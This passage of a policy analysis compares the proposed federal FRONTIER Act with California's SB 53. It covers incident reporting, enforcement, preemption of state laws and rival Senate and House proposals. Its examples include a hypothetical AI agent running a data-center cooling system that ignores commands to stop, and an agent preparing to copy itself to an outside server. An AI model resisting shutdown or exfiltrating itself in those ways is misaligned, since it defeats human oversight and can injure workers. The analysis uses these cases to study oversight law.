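The bill assigns incident reports and enforcement to different officials, much as SB 53 does. The Under Secretary would receive the reports but couldn't fine anyone. The US Attorney General could ask a court to impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation and to order the company to comply. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a report that arrived 20 days late could cost the company up to $20 million. These penalties would apply to frontier developers of every size.

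The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to send incident reports to the US Attorney General, who would automatically receive only redacted audits and assessments. State attorneys general could learn more by opting in to receive both incident reports and risk summaries, and could then sue for the same penalties. Only attorneys general may opt in, so OES couldn't get the documents this way.

The federal government would have priority in these cases. A state attorney general would normally have to give notice before suing, and the US Attorney General could join the case. If the US Attorney General sued separately over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. It could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding resolution, so a lenient federal settlement might end the state's case too.

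Another weakness is that an administration that didn't want states involved could delay their joining. States would opt in "pursuant to" regulations from the Under Secretary, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary *may* write those regulations and sets no deadline. A state attorney general might go to court to demand a way to opt in, but until that suit succeeded, the US Attorney General could be the only one able to sue.

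### What the public would learn

The public could read companies' frameworks and transparency reports, redacted audits and assessments, and a list of registered large developers. The Secretary would also publish redacted versions of final emergency orders. Provisional orders would go to congressional committees within three days, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish them.

By January 1, 2028, and every year after that, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President a report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents reviewed. If the reporting channel opened on August 28, 2027, the first report would cover about four months. The bill doesn't explicitly require the Under Secretary to put the report online.

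The bill exempts verifiers' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records, but contains no similar exemption for incident reports. The Act's existing exemptions for trade secrets and law enforcement would protect some of the information in those reports, and the Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff who needed it.

### Which state laws would the bill displace?

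The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside auditing and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the intended targets.

The word "new" makes this less certain than the summary suggests. It could refer to any duty a state adds to what developers would otherwise owe, including those in SB 53. It could also refer only to duties that states create after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the clause in the second way, as stopping states from passing new laws. The first reading is more likely, because the clause covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them and because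 it fits the sponsors' stated aim. But the summary isn't part of the statute, and a state that wanted to keep its law would have a reasonable argument for the second.

States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. They could regulate how other businesses use AI, protect children from harmful AI systems, and set conditions for their own purchases.

The preemption clause has no delayed start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal reporting channel could take another 180 days, and companies would have at least a year to publish federal frameworks. If the first reading is right, state duties would end before the federal ones began.

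### Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI Act

The Hugging Face attack became public in the same month as the bill, and some House members quickly wanted the bill to do more. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for language on containing models and for a committee vote in September. On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

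On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. Targeted News Service carried the announcement, which promised the full bill text later. The revision would make three changes to the administrator's job:

- **A proper office.** An assistant secretary, confirmed by the Senate, would lead an Office of AI Security.
- **Near misses.** The federal system would cover events that came close to causing harm, as well as incidents.
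- **Corrective orders.** The government could order a company to fix a problem.

The first change addresses the complaint that the July bill barely created an office. It would give senators a say in who led the office, though the office would start more slowly. An assistant secretary normally ranks below an under secretary, but a confirmed official with an established office would probably have more authority in practice than one mentioned only in a definition.

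The July definition already covers many near misses, because a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. Adding near misses would therefore matter most when a safeguard barely held, as when an engineer happened to notice an agent preparing to copy itself to an outside server. Such cases are far more common than real escapes, so the new office would need clear rules about which ones to report.

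Corrective orders may be the most useful addition. Under the July bill, the government could receive a verifier's warning or suspend a model in an emergency, but could do almost nothing in between. If anyone in government had known about OpenAI's weak test environment in the spring of 2026, an order to repair it would have been more suitable than a shutdown.

These changes had not replaced the July text by the time of Trahan's announcement. Readers cannot tell from a summary how broad a corrective power would be or how courts would review it, and the effect on state laws will depend on the exact wording of the preemption clause.

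An outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, also appeared on November 19. It is at the same early stage, and its sponsors can still change its choice of administrator and its treatment of state laws before they put the outline into bill text.

### The Senate negotiations

Three senators have been negotiating a different kind of law: majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters' account of the terms, which came from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the discussions.

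The senators were considering a duty of care that would require companies to design their most capable models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws, but by mid-September the senators had not published text showing how many.

Negotiators hadn't agreed on who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any deal to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, including the AI safety researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so CAISI is an obvious candidate. It would need far more people if every leading model had to pass its tests before release, because an understaffed center would either delay releases across the industry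 or rush the tests and miss problems.

The House bill's emergency orders could stop a company from developing a model or using it internally. If the Senate's blocking power covered only releases, it couldn't be used to stop a dangerous test inside a laboratory.

Cruz said he was working with the other two senators on catastrophic risks that involve biological or nuclear threats. The House bill also covers cyberattacks and loss of control. Cruz had canceled a committee vote before the August recess to concentrate on child safety legislation, and said in September that the committee might hold a vote.

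### A board instead of an official

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a different administrator. A bill text published in July by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The bill would define a frontier model as one that performs, or could perform after modification, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. The definition does not depend on how much computing power went into the model.

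A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed 10^26 operations. Under Warner's definition, someone has to examine the finished model and make a judgment that companies could dispute. But the definition would also cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous, which the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have no power over.

### What happens when this Congress ends

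H.R. 9925 will die if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. Its sponsors include Obernolte, Trahan, Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin, and Democrat Scott Peters.

| Proposal | Main administrator | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
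| Great American AI Act | Director of CAISI | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| House Science bill on the federal AI center | Secretary of Commerce | Approved by one committee, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Assistant secretary leading an Office of AI Security | Summary, November 2026 |
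| SAFE AI Act | Open until there is a bill text | Outline, November 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's proposal | Not agreed by mid-September | Negotiations |
| Warner's proposal | Artificial Intelligence Risk Board | Bill text, July 2026 |

Congress could still attach one of these proposals to a larger bill in December, as it often does to pass complicated legislation at the end of a session. The House and Senate would have to agree within weeks on questions that had divided them for months, starting with who would administer the law.

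The deadline matters less to the drafts and outlines because they have no formal status to lose. Sponsors of a dead bill can also introduce the same text again in January, with a new number, and hold new hearings, but many don't, or they rewrite it completely. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes a bill that would have created another administrator, an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office with the power to keep risky models off the market. Its sponsors proposed it on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA now lists it as defunct.

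## What would change if a federal administrator took over?

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, OES would probably stop receiving reports from AI developers. The Attorney General would probably lose the power to seek penalties under SB 53, but could opt in to a federal system and see more reports than now. Federal officials would learn of more incidents than OES does, and sooner, but would have no general power to make a company fix a fault. Representative Lori Trahan's November 2026 revision would add that power.

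| Function | California under SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | OES, within 15 days | Under Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours; state attorneys general may opt in to receive them | An Office of AI Security, which would also receive reports of near misses |
| Following up | OES must review reports but can't demand more | Under Secretary must review reports and can order a new assessment of a very large developer | No change announced |
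| Making rules | OES, only to accept a federal reporting rule | Under Secretary, on safety frameworks, the content of reports and verifiers | No change announced |
| Ordering corrections | Neither office | No direct power to order a repair; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | The government could order a company to fix a problem |
| Penalizing | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in; up to $1 million per violation per day | No change announced |
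| Publishing | Annual reports from OES and the Attorney General | Under Secretary's annual report to Congress, a list of large developers, and the Secretary's final emergency orders | No change announced |

The revision is only a summary so far, so its bill text could change other functions too.

The difference in rulemaking authority would affect every report. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the Under Secretary's authority as "narrow", but OES has almost none. If OES added a question about the cause of an incident to its form, a company might legally leave it blank, whereas the Under Secretary could require an answer.

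### The data-center accident under the federal bill

In the earlier example, at 10 a.m. on March 1, 2027, an AI agent running a data center's cooling system ignored commands to stop, and a burst pipe burned a technician. This table shows how each law would apply to those events if the federal reporting channel were already open.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| March 1: the company calls the fire department | Meets the 24-hour deadline | Probably not enough, because the company must tell a law enforcement agency |
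| March 12: the company files its report | Four days early | Eight days late, with a penalty of up to $8 million |
| March 24: the company learns of a second injury | Amending the report is optional | Probably optional, unless the Under Secretary's rules require updates |
| Officials want to know why the stop commands failed | OES can only ask | The Under Secretary's rules could require every report to explain the cause |
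| Variation: the pipe destroys $5 million of equipment and hurts nobody | No report | A report within 72 hours |

A call to the fire department counts as notice under SB 53 because the company may notify any appropriate authority, including a public safety agency. The U.S. House text requires notice to a law enforcement agency. That may be an oversight, since firefighters could do more than police about a burst pipe. A careful company would call both the fire department and a law enforcement agency.

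Neither law would give officials much control over the repair. If the company decided to reconnect the agent on March 15 without finding the fault, no office could stop it under SB 53. Under the federal bill, the US Attorney General could ask a court to make the company follow its own safety framework, but that would help only if the company had promised a working shutdown system in that framework.

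The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the agent's model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Burns to one technician fall far short of the 50-casualty threshold, but a large data center can hold more than $1 billion of equipment, so the Secretary might have grounds to suspend the model if the agent could plausibly destroy all of it.

The Under Secretary probably couldn't order an outside assessment either. That power covers only very large developers, which have revenue above $5 billion over 36 months and spend heavily on AI. A company with $600 million in annual revenue would have about $1.8 billion over that period. The corrective orders in Trahan's revision would suit this accident much better, because the government could require a working stop command before the agent ran again.

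### Would the people who can sue see the reports?

In California, OES can receive evidence of a violation and never show it to the Attorney General. A federal takeover would not automatically fix this, because the FRONTIER Act also separates receiving incident reports from enforcing the law, and it does not require the Under Secretary to pass those reports to the US Attorney General.

The federal access rule is also stricter. Under SB 53, only people with a specific need to know can see reports about internal use. The federal bill applies that limit to every incident report and risk summary, so a cautious Commerce official would have more reason than an OES official to keep a report inside the office.

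State attorneys general who opted in would avoid the problem, because they would receive incident reports and internal-use risk summaries without waiting for anyone to refer a case. They could also receive outside verifiers' assessments and referrals, and ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. California's Attorney General could end up with more information than under SB 53, and more than the US Attorney General would have.

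SB 53's public records exemption covers incident reports submitted to OES but not copies the Attorney General receives from a federal office. To withhold those copies from the public, the Attorney General would have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for investigative files.

Congress could go further and put reporting and enforcement in one department. That would remove the handoff between agencies, but company lawyers would then treat every report as evidence for a lawsuit, and companies would be less candid. This would matter less for an office that could require particular facts than for OES, which depends on what companies choose to write. But required questions can't cover everything, and an engineer who suspected a wider fault but couldn't prove it might leave the suspicion out.

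This would matter most for the near misses in Trahan's revision. A company that fully described a near miss might receive an expensive corrective order, so it would have a reason to call the event minor. Congress could reduce the problem by letting officials use a near-miss report to order repairs but not to seek penalties. The aviation reporting program protects pilots in a similar way.

Merging the offices isn't necessary to fix the handoff anyway. A duty to forward any report that suggested a violation would be enough.

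### How OES could accept a federal rule

California can already give way to a federal reporting rule without any preemption by Congress. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the federal designation clause, in section 22757.13(h) to (j). It works in four steps:

1. OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. They don't have to require any report to California.
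2. A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to OES.
3. As far as the developer meets the federal rule, California treats it as complying with section 22757.13.
4. If the developer doesn't meet the federal rule, it violates SB 53.

OES must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the test. A developer can also withdraw its declaration and return to California's rule.

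OES has probably not designated a federal rule yet, because no existing one clearly qualifies. For example, the rule requiring listed companies to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents is meant to protect investors. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would probably qualify, since it covers more incidents than SB 53's and has a shorter deadline. But the Under Secretary could later raise the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations. Models between the two thresholds would then fall outside the federal rule, and OES might have to revoke the designation.

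Because the clause covers guidance documents, it could also give a voluntary federal standard legal force. Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, published guidance recommending reports within 72 hours, and OES designated that guidance. A company that had declared its intent to follow it would break California law by missing the deadline, even though CAISI couldn't punish the company.

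Incident reports could bypass OES. If the data-center company had chosen the 72-hour federal rule, its report would have been due in Washington on March 4. Filing on March 12 would have violated SB 53, even though California's ordinary deadline was March 16. The Attorney General could have sought up to $1 million in addition to any federal penalty.

The company might dispute the state penalty. Section 22757.15 penalizes a large developer that "fails to report an incident as required by Section 22757.13", and the company could argue that this refers to California's own 15-day deadline. But section 22757.13 is better read as requiring the company to meet the federal deadline once it had chosen the federal rule.

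The Attorney General would also need to find out that a report was late. OES wouldn't have a copy, and the designation clause doesn't require the federal office to send one. A covered employee could still warn the Attorney General, because breaking the designated federal rule would violate SB 53. Designation is optional, so OES could also wait to designate a federal rule until the federal office agreed to share reports with California.

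A designation would leave the rest of SB 53 in place. Large developers would still send internal-use risk summaries to OES, because that duty is in section 22757.12. They would also still have to publish and follow their safety frameworks. But OES's annual report would omit incidents reported only to the federal government, so a drop in the count might mean only that more companies had chosen the federal rule.

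### What preemption would leave to California

OES could reverse a designation, but only Congress could reverse preemption. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

A court could read the FRONTIER Act's ban on "new substantive obligations" for AI developers as displacing SB 53, as the sponsors intend, or as blocking only laws that states pass later. The table shows what would change under each reading.

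| Situation | What OES would receive | What the Attorney General could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| OES designates a federal rule and Congress preempts nothing | Risk summaries, public reports, and incident reports from developers that stay with California's rule | All of SB 53, including the federal rule for developers that choose it |
| The July bill displaces SB 53 | Public reports | General state laws, whistleblower protections, and the federal act after opting in |
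| The July bill blocks only later state laws | Everything it receives now | All of SB 53, and the federal act after opting in |
| The June draft's three-year ban displaces SB 53 | Probably only public reports until the ban ends | General state laws and some federal penalties, then SB 53 again |

If the July bill displaced SB 53, OES could still accept reports from the public through its portal, because doing so imposes no duty on developers. OES would also still have to produce an annual report, though it might be empty.

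The Attorney General would keep more of its role than the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they cover disclosures by employees, while the federal ban concerns disclosures by developers. The protections would also become more important. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower section, which covered the whole industry. A safety engineer who warned the Under Secretary about a possible catastrophe might have to rely on California's law, which protects covered employees' reports to federal authorities as well as to the Attorney General.

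The state's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably also continue, because it relies on the kind of general laws the federal bill preserves. But the Attorney General could no longer base an unfair competition claim on an SB 53 duty that Congress had displaced.

The Attorney General could also argue that California can still penalize a company under SB 53 for failing to follow its safety framework, even if the state can no longer require the company to publish it. The federal ban covers disclosure, audits and reporting, and following a framework is none of these. A company would reply that the duties to publish and follow a framework can't be separated, and a court might well agree.

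If the ban covered only later laws, OES and the Attorney General could continue their current work, but the Legislature couldn't require companies to report more kinds of incident. California would keep its current definition, which OES says did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The Legislature also couldn't require the independent testing for catastrophic risks that Newsom's administration recommended in November.

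The ban might allow the most forceful of those recommendations, an emergency shutdown power, because it does not fit easily under disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. California might then keep the right to create that power but lose the reports it would use to decide when to act. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order would conflict with the Secretary of Commerce's emergency powers.

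The June draft's three-year ban would have had broader but shorter effects. State attorneys general could still have sought penalties, though a federal suit could have put their own suits on hold, according to the Washington Examiner. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft set a minimum revenue even for ordinary frontier developers. A company with a powerful model but revenue below that minimum could therefore have stopped reporting to California without having to report to the federal government.

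Nobody can yet say what California would keep under Trahan's revision or the Senate proposal, because neither had a published preemption clause when their sponsors last described them.

### Is one national office better?

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue mainly for uniform rules. Representative Jay Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Cosponsor Scott Peters contrasts uniform standards with a patchwork of rules across fifty states (Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

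A federal administrator would at first reduce the work of incident reporting only a little. The data-center company might have to notify four offices in three states, but those states use the same four kinds of incident and the reports can be short. The case for a federal administrator will become stronger if New York's new office writes detailed rules and other states pass different laws. A company could then spend the first days after an accident working out which facts each state required.

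In a 2026 Washington Legal Foundation article, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argues that the federal government can't solve the problem of state AI laws in court, because a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and the challengers must prove that law unconstitutional. He gives the example of Colorado, where a lawsuit quickly stopped enforcement of one law. xAI sued to block the state's AI law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later.

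Variety among the states also has value. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as "laboratories of democracy" trying different approaches. The FRONTIER Act resembles a combination of state laws, with SB 53's incident types, New York's control over reporting schedules, and audits like those in Illinois. A permanent ban would stop states from testing the next improvement, such as a good definition of a near miss.

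Expertise is a better argument for a federal office. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, wants a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. CAISI's testers already work in the Commerce Department, while Newsom requested two positions in his budget for OES's SB 53 work. Federal officials could also compare a theft of model weights with classified intelligence about foreign hackers. State officials can hold security clearances, but they depend on federal agencies to share intelligence.

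These are good reasons to send reports to a federal office as well as to California, but not instead of California. SB 53 already lets OES pass incident reports to the federal government. The new Under Secretary wouldn't automatically get CAISI's staff.

One argument for keeping a role for the states is that a federal administration could protect a company by ignoring the company's reports and declining to sue. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary, and the President can dismiss both the Secretary and the US Attorney General. California's governor has similar influence over OES but can't dismiss the state's Attorney General.

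State officials have repeatedly defended this independence. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed an earlier attempt to put preemption in the annual defense bill, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back Again Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*, and a group of 40 had opposed a similar proposal in May 2025. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that the June draft also worried state lawmakers.

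Supporters of the July bill can answer that it keeps a second enforcer, since state attorneys general could opt in and sue. This substantial concession would let a state act alone if the US Attorney General did nothing. It would help less if the Under Secretary delayed the opt-in, or if the US Attorney General sued and settled cheaply.

The bill's timing is harder to defend. ARI objects that preemption would be immediate and permanent, while the private verifiers meant to check companies' safety would take years to set up. Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and displaced SB 53. If the first suitable verifier got its license on January 1, 2028, the largest companies would have until January 1, 2029, to hire one.

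The gap in incident reporting would be shorter. If the data-center accident happened on April 1, 2027, SB 53 would no longer apply, and the federal reporting channel might not open until late August. The company would have to warn the police within 24 hours if workers were still in danger, because that duty doesn't depend on the new channel. But it might not have to report the accident to any AI safety office.

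The gap could also reopen later. If Congress didn't fund the office, or a court struck down part of the federal system but left the ban on state laws in place, OES couldn't simply resume collecting reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls displacing state laws "a bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review.

Congress could remove much of this risk by amending the bill to keep state reporting duties in force until the Under Secretary certified that the federal channel was working, and to restore those duties automatically if the channel closed. Companies would still have a single national recipient for their reports, but only while it had staff to read them.
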